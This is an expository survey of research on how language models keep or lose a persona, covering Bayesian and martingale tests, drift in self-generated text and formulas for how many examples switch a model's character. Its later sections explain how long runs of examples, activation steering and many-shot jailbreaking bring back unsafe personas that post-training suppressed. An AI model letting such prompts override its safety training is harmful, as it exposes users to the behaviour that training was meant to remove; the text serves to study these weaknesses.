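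If a story scores 1 when the innkeeper stays grumpy and 0 otherwise, the expected score is p, the probability that he stays grumpy. The score is highest when p is 1, even though only 30 per cent of the innkeepers in the training stories stay grumpy. Developers often add a penalty for moving away from the original model. With a penalty of strength β, the best policy multiplies the original probability of each story by e^(R/β), where R is the story's score, and rescales the results to sum to 1. For β = 0.5, this raises p from 0.3 to 0.76, and a weaker penalty raises it further.

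Reinforcement learning can reward inconsistency as easily as consistency, depending on the reward function R. Rewarding correct answers to mathematics problems has no direct bearing on the persona, but human raters who dislike contradictions will reward a steady one. Lu and colleagues describe the assistant persona as the product of several training processes, including supervised examples, human feedback and training against a written specification, so it is hard to attribute its steadiness to any one of them.

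### Rewarding consistency over many turns

Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Consistently Simulating Human Personas with Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning*, trained models with consistency as the reward. They wanted models to stand in for people when researchers train or test other AI systems, but simulated patients with depression tended to drop the persona and act "cured" after a few kind words from the therapist.

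They defined three measures, all of which rely on a judge J, a larger language model that answers 1 if two pieces of text are consistent and 0 if they aren't. For a persona description P and a character's lines r₁ to r_T, prompt-to-line consistency is the share of lines that fit the description:

(1/T) Σ J(P, r_t)

Line-to-line consistency is the share of lines, from the second onwards, that contradict no earlier line:

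(1/(T − 1)) Σ min_{i<t} J(r_i, r_t)

The third measure, Q&A consistency, uses K questions about the persona. After each turn, the judge compares the answer a_k implied by the description with the answer â_{t,k} implied by the conversation so far:

(1/TK) Σ_t Σ_k J(a_k, â_{t,k})

In two of the three models tested before the new training, prompt-to-line consistency fell as conversations grew longer, while line-to-line consistency rose. A line can depart from the description without contradicting the character's earlier lines, so a model may abandon its assigned persona and still be consistent with itself.

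Abdulhai and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to play a chat partner, a student with a preferred way of learning, and a patient in counselling. They began with supervised fine-tuning on simulated dialogues. They then used either PPO, a reinforcement learning method, with each new line scored for prompt-to-line consistency, or KTO, which trains the model on existing lines marked as good or bad. The table gives prompt-to-line consistency in new conversations.

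| Role | Original model | Supervised | KTO | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat partner | 0.62 | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.98 |
| Student | 0.82 | 0.83 | 0.59 | 0.99 |
| Patient | 0.66 | 0.56 | 0.34 | 0.90 |

Reinforcement learning made a large difference for the student and the patient. For the chat partner, supervised fine-tuning did as well as reinforcement learning, so a model doesn't always need a reward to stay in character. In 60-turn conversations, the patient's score was 0.88 after PPO and 0.57 for the original model. However, these scores use the measure that PPO had optimised, and the new conversations used existing personas, so they provide little evidence about unfamiliar characters.

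A high consistency score can also reflect poor prediction. One persona is Henry, a construction manager who hides his feelings behind jokes and thinks talking about them is a waste of time. In a sample conversation, a therapist gently presses him for several turns, and he admits he's afraid that he isn't the man he thought he was. The judge marks this line as inconsistent. Yet a guarded man might well say it at that point, and a good predictor would allow for that. Abdulhai and colleagues acknowledge that their reward may penalise justified changes of this kind.

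### Practising on its own dialogues

In *OSPD*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a model on its own dialogues without a reward for consistency. One copy of the model is given only a 100-token summary of a character and writes that character's lines. A second, slowly updated copy is given a profile of about 2,000 tokens. Training moves the first copy's probabilities towards the second's at every token the first copy writes. The model is therefore trained on text that contains its own mistakes, but training doesn't reward a line for making later lines easier.

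With Xu and colleagues' method, consistency with the profile fell from 88.2 to 83.0 out of 100 between 10-turn and 60-turn dialogues. It fell from 86 to 74 with their version of Abdulhai and colleagues' method, and from 82 to 60 with supervised fine-tuning. Xu and colleagues think long practice dialogues teach the model to recover from small slips. Replacing the model's own dialogues with text from elsewhere hurt performance more than any other change they tried, which supports this. But they trained each version only once, so the smaller differences between methods may be chance. They also filtered out dialogues that went badly out of character, which presumably gave the model less practice at recovering from serious lapses.

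Most work on reinforcement learning for personas concerns fictional game characters, according to *CustomerSim* (2026). Other recent projects aim for something more flexible than a fixed character. *R²A* (2026) observes that the same persona behaviour can help in one context and do harm in another. It first trains the model on a detailed persona description, then removes the description and uses feedback from tasks to adjust when and how the model expresses the persona. *PHASE-Tree* (2026) keeps a written record of each character. The character's identity is permanent, but the story can update the entries for traits, situations and moods. Henry's admission could then change the record instead of counting as an error.

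### What each stage could produce

Pretraining directly rewards predictive consistency, and self-conditioning needs no separate reward. A drive to keep a persona consistent could appear only as a side effect. The loss would penalize such a drive if it made the model underestimate how often characters change in the training documents, but nothing would correct it in contexts unlike any of those documents.

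Supervised fine-tuning can produce something that looks like a drive to keep a persona consistent. If the assistant in the example conversations never changes, however hard users push, a model that predicts those conversations well will predict that the assistant never changes. Such an assistant seems far more stubborn than people in ordinary text, but the model is only accurately predicting its latest training data.

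Xu and colleagues' method trains a model to return to a character even when its own recent lines suggest a different one. It uses two copies of the model. One sees a profile of the character and sets the training targets for the other, which can't see the profile. After training, the model may therefore keep a persona more firmly than its visible context warrants, relying on information about the character stored in its weights.

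Reinforcement learning can directly reward a drive to keep a persona consistent, and Abdulhai and colleagues' score does so whenever it penalizes a change that the conversation has justified. They didn't test whether their model had acquired such a drive. It may have learned only to follow the description in the prompt, in which case rewriting the description halfway through should change the character at once. A better test would keep the description the same, have the model play a patient who is anxious about a biopsy, and then tell the patient that the result is clear. Real patients would often be relieved, and a model with the drive would express relief less often than they do.

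## Whether real models update as Bayes' rule requires

Trained networks only approximate the perfect predictor of the earlier examples, and their errors could make a persona firmer or weaker than the evidence warrants. One way to check is to have a model extend some data, include those additions in its input, and measure whether its predictions change on average. Under Bayes' rule, predictions have the martingale property, so they should stay the same on average.

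### Coins, numbers and fevers

Falck and colleagues ran the first direct test, on Llama 2, Mistral, two sizes of GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. They used three kinds of invented data:

- tosses of a coin that came up 1 with a probability of 0.3, 0.5 or 0.7, and 0 otherwise
- numbers from a normal distribution with a variance of 1
- records of patients, half of them with a fever, where 70 per cent of the feverish patients and 30 per cent of the others had a disease

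The prompt stated that the observations were independent and came from the same source, so their order carried no information.

In a typical coin test, the model saw 50 tosses and then generated more in each of 200 separate runs. Falck and colleagues calculated three statistics from these runs. The first compares the average of the first half of each run with that of the second half, which shows whether the share of 1s is rising or falling. The second checks whether, after the model has written a 1, a later toss is as likely to be a 1 as the next toss. The third measures uncertainty by estimating the coin's bias from each run and calculating how widely the estimates spread. The spread should roughly halve when the model has seen four times as many tosses.

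The first two statistics would not be exactly zero even for a Bayesian calculation, because of chance. Falck and colleagues therefore ran an ordinary Bayesian calculation through the same procedure 300 times, and counted a model as failing if its result fell outside the range that covered 95 per cent of the Bayesian results.

When the runs were half as long as the data, most models passed the coin-toss tests, and GPT-4 was the main exception. Failures were much more common when the runs were twice as long. Llama 2 and Mistral also generated runs ten times as long as the data, and these drifted steadily towards 1.

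On numbers centred on −1, every model except GPT-3.5 clearly failed even in short runs. But GPT-3.5's numbers varied too little, with a variance of about 0.71 when the prompt gave the true variance as 1. A Bayesian who is unsure of the average should produce numbers with a variance slightly above 1, so no prior could explain the result. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 also failed on the patient records.

As Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 saw more tosses, their uncertainty shrank too slowly. GPT-3.5 was also too confident after only a few. A strong prior near the right answer could explain the early confidence, but a model with that prior should have been even more certain later. The larger GPT-3 and Mistral came closer to the Bayesian curve.

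GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the only models in the study that had been through instruction tuning (a form of post-training), generally did worst. Falck and colleagues suggest that this training may have made them less Bayesian. The comparison between GPT-3.5 and the larger GPT-3 is suggestive because the two are otherwise similar, but it is only one pair.

### Why one failure counts

Falck and colleagues conclude that they have falsified the hypothesis that in-context learning is Bayesian. Any Bayesian learner that treats the order of its data as irrelevant must satisfy the martingale property, so one clear violation is enough to refute the hypothesis, however well the model predicts in other ways.

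The researchers tried not to count trivial deviations as evidence against Bayesian updating. A model with a 1 per cent chance of going astray at each step will do so at least once in 39 per cent of runs of 50 steps and 87 per cent of runs of 200. They therefore kept most runs short, removed outliers and worked out how large a deviation would be harmless in practice.

The main limitation they acknowledge is that the dataset was small, artificial and unlike most text. When they trained the smaller GPT-3 on similar data, it came closer to satisfying the property but still failed some of the checks. Some of the original failures may therefore reflect a lack of training on such data.

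The hypothesis they refuted also differs from the mixture of authors described earlier. Their test assumes that the model accepts the prompt's statement that the tosses are independent. But a person may well have made up a list of "random" tosses found online, and people tend to avoid long streaks. A model that allowed for this would treat the order as informative, and it could fail the test while still applying Bayes' rule to its own assumptions. The results rule out exact Bayesian inference about independent tosses, but not every kind of inference about who produced the text.

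### The price of order

Chlon, Khamis and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Bayesian in Expectation, Not Realization*, accept that real models are not exact Bayesian predictors. In the current version, revised since 2025, they argue that the useful question is how much the departures worsen predictions, which they measure as extra log loss compared with a Bayesian predictor.

After one rude sentence and one polite one, in either order, a perfect predictor of the newspaper letters gives a probability of about 0.4 that the next sentence is rude. A model might instead give 0.5 if the rude sentence came last and 0.2 if it came first.

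1. The extra loss is 0.029 bits in the first case and 0.151 in the second. If both orders are equally common, the average is 0.090.
2. Averaging the model's two predictions gives 0.35, which is closer to 0.4. The extra loss of this averaged prediction is only 0.008 bits.
3. The remaining 0.082 bits is the price of reading the sentences in one particular order.

In general, if b is the Bayesian prediction, q the model's prediction for one order and q̄ its average over orders, then

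average of D(b‖q) = D(b‖q̄) + cost of using a single order

The last term is never negative, and it is zero if order makes no difference.

For real models on simple data, the total extra loss was small. After 256 coin tosses, it was 0.020 bits per prediction for Qwen2.5-7B and 0.011 for the larger Qwen2.5-14B. Chlon and colleagues had mixed 1 per cent uniform guessing into the predictions to prevent infinite losses. The extra loss was larger on harder tasks. When Qwen2.5-7B continued a series of number pairs related by a noisy straight line, it was still 0.13 bits after 100 examples.

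After 256 tosses, the share of heads and the Bayesian prediction are almost the same, so a model could score well just by counting. After four tosses they differ, and the predictions of both Qwen models, averaged over toss orders, were clearly closer to the Bayesian one. But they were about equally close to the predictions of a simple rule that adds one imaginary head and one imaginary tail before counting. That rule is also Bayesian, with a slightly different prior.

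Chlon and colleagues traced much of the order effect to the numbers that encode each token's position in a transformer. Restarting those numbers at every example, with the same weights and text, cut the variation between orders about 21-fold. But in a second task, where the first example mattered more than the rest, the same change raised the loss from 0.12 to 0.66. Order often matters in ordinary text too. A diarist who is cheerful and then bleak is in a different state from one who is bleak and then cheerful, so a good predictor's output should depend on the order.

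### How a cheap error becomes a drift

Chlon and colleagues measured loss on data from outside the model, while Falck and colleagues measured drift in data the model had generated. An error can be tiny when measured as loss and large when measured as drift.

Suppose a hypothetical model always gives heads a probability 5 percentage points above the share of heads so far. On real tosses of a fair coin, this error adds about 0.007 bits per toss to the model's loss, which is less than the extra loss of either Qwen model. The real tosses also keep the share close to 50 per cent, so the error doesn't grow. But if the model is given 100 tosses, half of them heads, and generates 1,000 more, each surplus head raises the share and therefore the next prediction. By the end, the share of heads has risen to 62 per cent on average.

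Both groups can be right, because a model may predict other people's text very well and still drift when it continues its own. Log loss also doesn't distinguish errors that cancel out from errors that all go in the same direction, and only the second kind builds up into this drift.

### Asking the same question again and again

In *From Drift to Coherence*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) looked for drift in a more ordinary task. They gave Llama-3.1-8B a multiple-choice question and had it write a long list of answers, each generated with the earlier ones in its context. Its average probabilities shifted over roughly the first five answers and then levelled off. Starting the list with five answers the model had given independently removed most of the early drift. Kim and colleagues propose that a list of past answers gives the model information about how varied its answers are, and that a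 very short list gives too little.

The martingale property requires a stable average, but a stable average doesn't prove that the property holds or that the model has settled on a good answer. On one set of common-sense questions, lists that started empty favoured the right answer 50 per cent of the time, compared with 78 per cent when the model answered just once. Starting the lists with five independent answers restored the score to 78 per cent, so the odd format had probably moved the model away from its usual answers.

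"Prior-fitted" networks, which learn to predict as a Bayesian would by training on huge numbers of invented data sets, show a similar early drift. *Position* (2025) found that their predictions became slightly too narrow over the first few self-generated steps and then stabilised. Fortini, Petrone and colleagues (2026) report in *Uncertainty Decomposition for Bayes-Filtered Transformers via Bayesian Predictive Inference* that earlier studies had shown that TabPFN, a leading network of this kind for tables of data, violates the martingale property. But their own small transformer for coin tosses appeared to meet a weaker condition, which allows small drifts that cancel out, and its implied uncertainty after 200 tosses closely matched the exact answer.

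These networks predict numbers and table entries and have no persona to maintain. Their drift is a useful comparison because it shows how much error imperfect approximation alone can cause.

### Good decisions from a non-Bayesian network

Chen, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Is In-Context Reinforcement Learning a Posterior Sampler?*, tested transformers that learn to play slot machines from a record of earlier plays. In theory, with unlimited data and capacity, such a network should match Thompson sampling, a Bayesian method that draws a guess about each machine's payout from the posterior and plays the machine with the highest guess.

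A Bayesian player in these games needs only each machine's number of plays and total payout. When Chen and colleagues reordered the plays or replaced individual payouts while keeping those figures the same, the networks' choices shifted systematically in every test. The researchers also had one network, GDPT, generate further plays and payouts and read them back. It violated the martingale property in all but two of the settings they tried.

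With 5,000 samples per test, even a slight deviation can be statistically significant, so we can't tell from these failures how large the errors were. In one of the games, GDPT won about as much as Thompson sampling. A network that fails these tests may therefore still perform well, and good performance is poor evidence that a network is Bayesian inside.

Chen and colleagues then rebuilt two of their networks so that the order of the plays could not affect them. Both still reacted to the replaced payouts, so sensitivity to order cannot have been the main problem. In Chlon and colleagues' terms, some of the loss would remain even after averaging over every order.

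### Evidence inside a very small network

The most encouraging result for the Bayesian account comes from networks with only 4,051 weights each. In *Small Transformers Track Bayesian Evidence for Latent Common Causes*, Mohammadpour and Franke (2026) trained 45 of these networks on groups of three symbols in random order. One symbol stood for a cause and the other two for its effects, just as flu causes fever and a cough. Each effect matched the cause with probability 0.7, 0.8 or 0.9, depending on which of three alphabets the symbols came from.

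Under Bayes' rule, seeing two effects that agree should double the log odds of the matching cause compared with seeing one. In one alphabet, the training never scored the networks on predicting the cause after both effects, so they could get that case right only by applying what they had learned from the other alphabets.

The networks largely updated as Bayes' rule requires. The log odds were about right after one effect and rose after two, though to somewhat less than double. Mohammadpour and Franke also found a direction in the networks' activity that represented the belief about the cause. Shifting the activity along this direction changed the predictions for both the cause and the missing effect by about the amounts Bayes' rule prescribes.

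The mechanism looks little like Bayes' rule. Attention roughly averages the two effects, which preserves the direction of the evidence but loses the amount. A later step rescales the activity, which amplifies the belief according to how many symbols the network has seen. In the alphabet with the missing training, this amplification was too weak.

Mohammadpour and Franke caution that their results don't transfer directly to large models. But the error appeared exactly where training had not scored the answer, which is also the case for many persona prompts. The error was to undercount evidence, which would leave a character less firm than the evidence warrants.

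### Beliefs that harden during reasoning

One recent result does fit with a drive to keep a persona consistent. *Martingale Score* (He, Shirado and colleagues, 2025) studied how six chatbots changed their stated opinions as they reasoned step by step. The topics were future events, contested opinions from an online debating forum, and whether to accept scientific papers. A separate model, usually GPT-4o, rated the belief expressed at each step from 0 to 1.

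He and colleagues then checked whether the starting belief predicted the change in belief, which it wouldn't in a Bayesian reasoner. Their score is the slope of the change against the starting belief. If a chatbot begins 80 per cent sure of one claim and 30 per cent sure of another, a score of 0.1 means the 50-point gap widens by 5 points at each step.

The score was positive in 51 of 54 combinations of chatbot, topic and instructions. It averaged 0.04 for forecasts, 0.09 for paper decisions and 0.10 for contested opinions. Telling the chatbots to think critically made little difference overall. Among the forecasts, higher scores were associated with less accurate predictions. When two copies of a chatbot debated a forecast instead, none of the 18 scores differed significantly from zero.

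This pattern could reflect a tendency to defend an opinion because it came first, or a habit learned from essays, since people often open an argument cautiously and end it firmly. The ratings measure what the text expresses, so a model with that habit would show the same pattern even if its prediction of the final verdict never changed. All six systems were also post-trained, so the result doesn't show what pretraining alone produces.

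### Repeating a sentence

Repetition is the simplest case of a model's output making more of the same output likely. *Learning to Break the Loop* (2022) called this self-reinforcement and found it stronger for sentences that were more probable to begin with. Greedy decoding picks such sentences, so it is especially likely to get stuck in a loop. *Penalty Decoding* (2023) confirmed that the effect is pronounced under greedy decoding and that random sampling reduces it.

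In *Understanding In-Context Learning from Repetitions* (2023), researchers repeated sentences from Wikipedia and books, along with strings of random words. The more copies the context contained, the higher the probability the model assigned to another copy. Even for the random strings, this probability rose from near zero to near 1. *Why Full-Duplex Speech Models Collapse in Long Conversations* (2026) reports something similar in models that listen and speak at the same time. The more times researchers inserted the word "purple" into a model's output, the more often the model used it over the next 20 seconds.

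Some of this repetition is good prediction. A text that repeats the same nonsense ten times is probably a chorus, a form or a computer error, so it is reasonable to predict an eleventh copy. To show that a model repeats too much, an experimenter would have to compare the probability it assigns to an eleventh copy with how often real documents contain one after the first ten.

Copying a sentence also differs from believing it. If a stranger tells you ten times that he is a doctor, you have little more evidence than when he told you once. A model that counted every repetition as independent evidence would become far too confident. If each repetition doubled the odds that he is a doctor, twenty would multiply them by about a million.

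In *Not All Answers Are Contextually Persuadable* (International Conference on Machine Learning, 2026), Hu, Luo and colleagues gave a model a question along with one assertion of an answer, repeated N times, and examined what happens as N grows without limit. They proved that, in the common type of transformer they studied, the prediction approaches a fixed limit that depends on the question. This happens because attention takes a weighted average over the context, and each further copy of the same text changes that average less. For some questions, the model eventually gives the repeated answer, but for others no number of copies is enough.

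Tests on six open models with three sets of questions gave broadly similar results. After 1,000 copies, most layers of most models had nearly stopped changing, but on one question set, fewer than half of Qwen2.5-1.5B's layers had done so.

So repeating an assertion doesn't keep adding to its weight indefinitely. This limit comes from the network's structure, so it doesn't show that the model has learned to discount repetition, and it may still give one person's claim far too much weight. The proof also covers only exact copies. An innkeeper who complains about the weather, then the soup and then the guests provides new evidence of his temper each time, so his persona could keep getting firmer.

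### Why drift is not enough

If a model assigns probability 0.6 to the innkeeper it is playing being grumpy, the martingale property requires that probability to remain 0.6 on average after the model writes a few replies and reads them back. A drive to keep the persona consistent could raise the average, but so could any error that happened to favour grumpiness, and the experiments above found many errors in systems with no persona to keep.

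The direction of the drift gives some help in telling a drive for consistency from a simple bias. When Llama 2 and Mistral extended their coin tosses, the share of 1s kept rising. A drive to continue the established pattern should have pushed a coin that mostly landed on 0 further towards 0, so the rise looks more like a bias towards 1. A similar test for personas would start some runs with a slightly grumpy innkeeper and others with a slightly jolly one. A bias towards grumpiness would make both grumpier, whereas a drive would make the grumpy one grumpier and the jolly one jollier.

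Even that result would be ambiguous, because a model that overcounts all evidence would also exaggerate both characters. A kind remark from the grumpy innkeeper could help tell the two explanations apart, since a model that overcounts evidence should overreact to it, whereas a model with a drive to keep the persona consistent would underreact. But a model continuing its own text may rarely produce such a remark.

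## How many examples it takes to change a persona

A model that starts out as a polite assistant will usually drop that persona if its context contains enough replies in another character. The number of replies needed depends on how improbable the new persona was at the start and on how much each reply shifts the model's predictions. Experiments can estimate both, which gives another way to look for a drive to keep a persona consistent. A model with such a drive would need more evidence to change persona than a good predictor does.

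### Five unpleasant personas

In *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026) filled a chat model's context with answers from a new persona and measured how quickly the model adopted it. Of the five personas they tested, three represented psychology's "dark triad" traits of psychopathy, Machiavellianism and narcissism, one was a moral nihilist, and one believed that life has no meaning. Each persona had 1,000 yes-or-no questions about whether the model would make a given statement. The persona would answer "yes" to half of them, so the model couldn't match it by always giving the same answer.

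Each prompt contained up to 128 questions with the persona's answers, formatted as earlier chat turns, followed by a new question. For each number of examples, Bigelow and colleagues averaged the probability that the model gave to the persona's answer over 100 random prompts. They worked mainly with Llama-3.1-8B and repeated the tests on Qwen-2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B. All three models were post-trained and normally reject these personas.

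The probability rose slowly over the first examples, then quickly, then levelled off near 1. In some runs the researchers also used activation steering, which pushes the network's internal activity along a direction for the persona. They found each direction by taking the average activity on answers that fit the persona and subtracting the average on answers that don't.

### The formula

Bigelow and colleagues describe all these results with one equation for the log odds that the model has adopted the persona:

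log odds = a·m + b + γN^(1−α)

- b is the log odds with no examples and no steering, or in Bayesian terms the prior.
- N is the number of examples, and γ sets how much they count.
- α sets how quickly further examples lose their value. If α is 0, every example adds the same amount, and if it lies between 0 and 1, each adds less than the one before.
- m is the strength of the steering, and a is the change in log odds that one unit of steering produces.

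These are natural logarithms, so log odds of −6 mean odds of about 1 to 400. The probability of the persona's answer is 1/(1 + e^(−log odds)), which traces an S-shaped curve as the log odds rise. The new persona becomes the likelier one when the log odds reach zero, at

N* = [−(a·m + b)/γ]^(1/(1−α))

If b is −6, γ is 1 and α is 0.5, the log odds reach zero at 36 examples, when the square root of N is 6. Steering that adds 2 to the log odds cuts this to 16. If α were 0, six examples would be enough without steering.

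| Examples | α = 0.5 | α = 0.5, prior raised by 2 | α = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.2% | 1.8% | 0.2% |
| 4 | 1.8% | 12% | 12% |
| 6 | 2.8% | 17% | 50% |
| 16 | 12% | 50% | over 99.9% |
| 36 | 50% | 88% | over 99.9% |
| 64 | 88% | 98% | over 99.9% |

In the second column, 16 examples have moved the log odds from −6 to −2, two-thirds of the way to the crossover, but the model still gives the new persona's answer only 12 per cent of the time. Someone who sampled a few replies at each length would see little change for a long while and then a sudden switch. The formula has no term for resistance, though this pattern could easily suggest one. The original persona looks stable only because the new persona's odds start so low.

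The crossover is also very sensitive to α. Raising α from 0.5 to 0.75 moves it from 36 examples to 1,296, so a small error in estimating α can make the predicted crossover much too high or too low.

### Why later examples count for less

In the earlier questionnaire example, each "yes" multiplied the odds by the same factor, which is the case of α = 0. Bigelow and colleagues allowed α to be higher based on measurements from earlier studies. *Many-shot Jailbreaking* (Anil, Durmus and colleagues, 2024), a study of overriding safety training with long runs of examples, had found that the log loss on the next example falls as a power of the number of examples.

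Under such a power law, the loss on the nth example exceeds its eventual floor by A/n^α, for some constant A. Adding this up over N examples gives roughly

A·N^(1−α)/(1−α)

which is the last term of the formula, with γ equal to A/(1−α). In the worked illustration, the first example adds 1 to the log odds and the thirty-sixth adds only 0.08. The slowdown is therefore an empirical pattern that Bigelow and colleagues built into their formula. They didn't derive it from Bayes' rule.

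Log odds that grow more and more slowly don't show that the models are bad Bayesians, because a perfectly Bayesian reader's log odds can grow this way too. A reader may be unsure how consistently a character behaves, as well as which character it is. If the reader starts out thinking every match rate from 0 to 1 is equally likely, the odds that the next answer will match the character are N + 1 to 1 after N matching answers. Nine matching answers bring the odds to 10 to 1, but it takes 99 to reach 100 to 1.

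The slowdown might also come from how attention works. Hu and colleagues proved that averaging in attention limits the effect of exact copies, and the same averaging may also weaken the effect of examples that differ.

The slowdown also occurs with prompts that don't threaten the assistant persona, which counts against a third possibility, that the model protects this persona by discounting contrary evidence. Anil and colleagues found power laws on harmless tasks too, including trivia and common-sense questions. Bigelow and colleagues taught Llama-3.1-8B to sort sentences from financial news with the labels "positive", "neutral" and "negative" swapped. No persona was at stake, but the model needed substantially more examples to learn this task than to take up the unpleasant personas.

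One test for a drive was whether a model discounts evidence against a persona more than evidence for it. The experiments can't answer this question because every example in a prompt supported the new persona.

### Steering as a change of prior

In the formula, steering adds the same amount to the log odds whether the context holds no examples or a hundred, so Bigelow and colleagues describe steering as a change of prior. The argument assumes the linear representation hypothesis, which implies that moving along a concept's direction strengthens the concept in proportion to the distance moved. If the log odds depend on the position along that direction, steering with strength m shifts them by a·m.

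The models behaved this way, within limits. Steering towards a persona moved the whole S-shaped curve towards fewer examples, and steering away moved it towards more. Calling the effect of steering a change in the prior is partly a convention, since adding 2 to the log odds gives the same total before or after the examples. But the result suggests that examples and steering act on the same quantity inside the network.

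For Llama-3.1-8B, the pattern held only up to a steering strength of about 3 for the dark-triad personas and 1.5 for the other two. Stronger steering made the answers drift towards chance, even when the context was full of consistent examples. Steering typically worked at only one or a few layers, and it had no clear effect in another model, Phi-4-mini. Narcissism responded less to steering than the other personas did and also needed more examples, perhaps because its questions give a weaker signal of the trait.

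### How good is the fit?

Bigelow and colleagues fitted the four constants separately for each model and persona, using 725 averages, one for each combination of 25 example counts and 29 steering strengths. They then left out a few neighbouring strengths at a time and predicted the results at those strengths from the rest. For Llama-3.1-8B, the correlation between predicted and measured probabilities averaged 0.98, and the correlation for crossover points was 0.97. The crossover correlation was also 0.97 for Gemma, but 0.91 for Qwen.

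Llama-3.1-70B, a much larger model, also gave a correlation of 0.98, but it adopted the personas after only a few examples. The formula's correlation was lower, at 0.87, for traits that the models readily express anyway, such as an interest in science.

These correlations are impressive for a fit with four constants, but they only test predictions at held-out steering strengths. The fits included every number of examples at the other strengths, so the correlations don't show that someone could forecast a model's behaviour after a hundred examples from its first ten. A high correlation also doesn't guarantee accurate counts, because predictions that were always double the true count would correlate perfectly. Each data point averages 100 prompts, so a single conversation could cross over much earlier or later, particularly since the order of examples affects real models.

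### Separating the prior from the learning

Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues (2024) took a more strictly Bayesian approach in *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning*. Their law keeps the mixture formula and adds one constant, K, for how efficiently the model learns from examples. With two possible sources, the expected probability of another example of the same kind after n of them is

[ρ₁P₁^(Kn+1) + ρ₂P₂^(Kn+1)] / [ρ₁P₁^(Kn) + ρ₂P₂^(Kn)]

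where ρ₁ and ρ₂ are the sources' prior probabilities, and P₁ and P₂ are the probabilities that each gives to such an example. The law can therefore distinguish a model that finds a persona improbable from one that is slow to learn it, or from one that doesn't know how the persona would behave.

Suppose a rude character has a prior probability of 1 per cent and makes a certain kind of remark 80 per cent of the time, while the usual character makes it 20 per cent of the time. With K at 1, each remark multiplies the odds by 4, and the rude character becomes more likely than the usual one after four remarks. Cutting the prior a hundredfold or halving K raises this to seven. The two changes differ when the prior is already low, because cutting the prior adds a fixed number of remarks, while halving K slows the learning and so doubles the number needed. From a prior of 0.01 per cent, another hundredfold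 cut adds only three or four remarks to the seven, while halving K raises the total to 14.

To see which of these post-training changes, Arora and colleagues trained small transformers on the synthetic GINC data, which mixed five sources in equal proportions. The priors they recovered were noisy but roughly equal, consistent with that mix, and longer examples raised K. They then fine-tuned the networks on text from only one of the sources. Light fine-tuning shifted the prior strongly towards that source but left the networks' knowledge of the others largely intact, so examples could still shift the networks back to the other sources. Larger networks needed more fine-tuning before the prior shifted. Heavier fine-tuning also damaged the networks' knowledge of the other sources.

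Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model to prefer one text over another, changed the networks' knowledge of every source, even the favoured one. With enough DPO training, all the laws fitted worse. The clear separation between prior and knowledge may therefore hold only under light supervised training.

Arora and colleagues found a similar pattern in real models. They compared the base and post-trained versions of Llama 3.1 8B and found that post-training lowered the prior probability of unsafe behaviour, but the behaviour still became dominant after enough examples. This fits the persona selection model, in which post-training makes one character more likely without removing the others.

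Arora and colleagues concede that the fits alone can't establish that the models are Bayesian. Across seven post-trained models with 1 to 405 billion weights, the Bayesian law's average error, relative to the average probability, was 0.163, compared with 0.160 for a simple logistic curve and 0.168 for a power law. Its one clear advantage was on the toy networks, where it made the best forecasts from the first 5 per cent of each curve. The law is also hard to reconcile with the formula of Bigelow and colleagues. In Arora's law, evidence builds up at a constant rate scaled by K, whereas in Bigelow's formula, α makes each example count for less than the last. Both describe the measurements well, so the fits provide little evidence about which is right.

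### Does every persona have a price?

If post-training lowers a persona's weight without removing it, some text may always be able to restore it. Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023) turned this idea into a theorem in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*. They use the mixture formula with just two parts, a bad one with weight w and a good one with weight 1 − w. They score each sentence for some behaviour, such as politeness, from −1 for very bad to +1 for very good. The theorem needs three assumptions:

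- The weight w is above zero, however small.
- The bad part behaves badly on average after every possible prompt, with an expected score no higher than some negative number s.
- The two parts stay distinguishable. In text from the bad part, each new sentence favours it over the good part by more than d units of log odds on average, no matter how much text came before.

Then for any small margin ε there is a prompt after which the whole model's expected score is below s + ε. Its length in sentences is at most about

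(1/d) × (log 1/w + log 1/ε + log 4)

The proof again uses Bayes' rule. Some text exists that raises the odds of the bad part by a factor of at least e^d per sentence, so with enough sentences the bad part comes to outweigh the rest, however small its starting weight. If that weight is two in a billion, with d at 5 and ε at 0.1 (plausible figures given Wolf and colleagues' rough estimates for Llama models), the bound is about five sentences. Making the weight a million times smaller adds only three more.

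The argument depends mostly on the assumption that the parts stay distinguishable, which is also the assumption most open to objection. Any set of probabilities can be split on paper into a better part and a worse part, but the worse part may not be a stable character that text can single out for as long as necessary. The hidden bad persona in the earlier discussion of the Waluigi effect behaved well in nine replies out of ten, so its ordinary replies did nothing to bring it out. A character might also reform partway through a story, which would violate the requirement that the bad part stay bad after every prompt. Pretraining pushes a network towards the mixture formula only in contexts like those in its training text, and the prompts in question may be very different.

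Wolf and colleagues discuss some of these limits and note that the theorem can still hold if the evidence per sentence shrinks slowly, although the prompt then has to be longer. In Bigelow and colleagues' formula, the evidence shrinks slowly enough that the total still grows without limit. But if the nth example added only 1/n² as much evidence as the first, all the examples together would add at most about 1.64 times as much as the first. A persona with a low enough prior would then never return, however long the context.

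Nobody can extract the good and bad parts from a real model, so Wolf and colleagues used a copy of Llama 2 13B chat, fine-tuned to behave badly, as a stand-in. As more of the copy's text was added to the ordinary chat model's context, its predictions converged on the copy's. The estimated turning point was three sentences, close to where the model's behaviour changed. This supports the predicted curve, but a model that only imitated the style of its context would converge in the same way.

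Wolf and colleagues also found that d was about five times smaller in the base model than in the chat model. They conjecture that post-training therefore makes bad behaviour both less likely and easier to single out. This goes beyond the finding by Arora and colleagues that light training mostly changed the prior.

Another theorem in the paper covers conversations, where the model's own replies become part of the evidence. A refusal is more probable under the good part, so each refusal strengthens the persona that produced it, and the user has to add more text to offset it. This self-conditioning can make an assistant harder to change even if it has no drive to stay the same.

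### Changing the curve

Many-shot jailbreaking showed in practice that examples can outweigh post-training. Anil and colleagues reported that ordinary safety training made the unwanted behaviour less likely at the start (a lower prior, in Arora's terms) but didn't slow the rate at which examples brought it back. Even training directly against such prompts didn't prevent the behaviour for prompts of every length.

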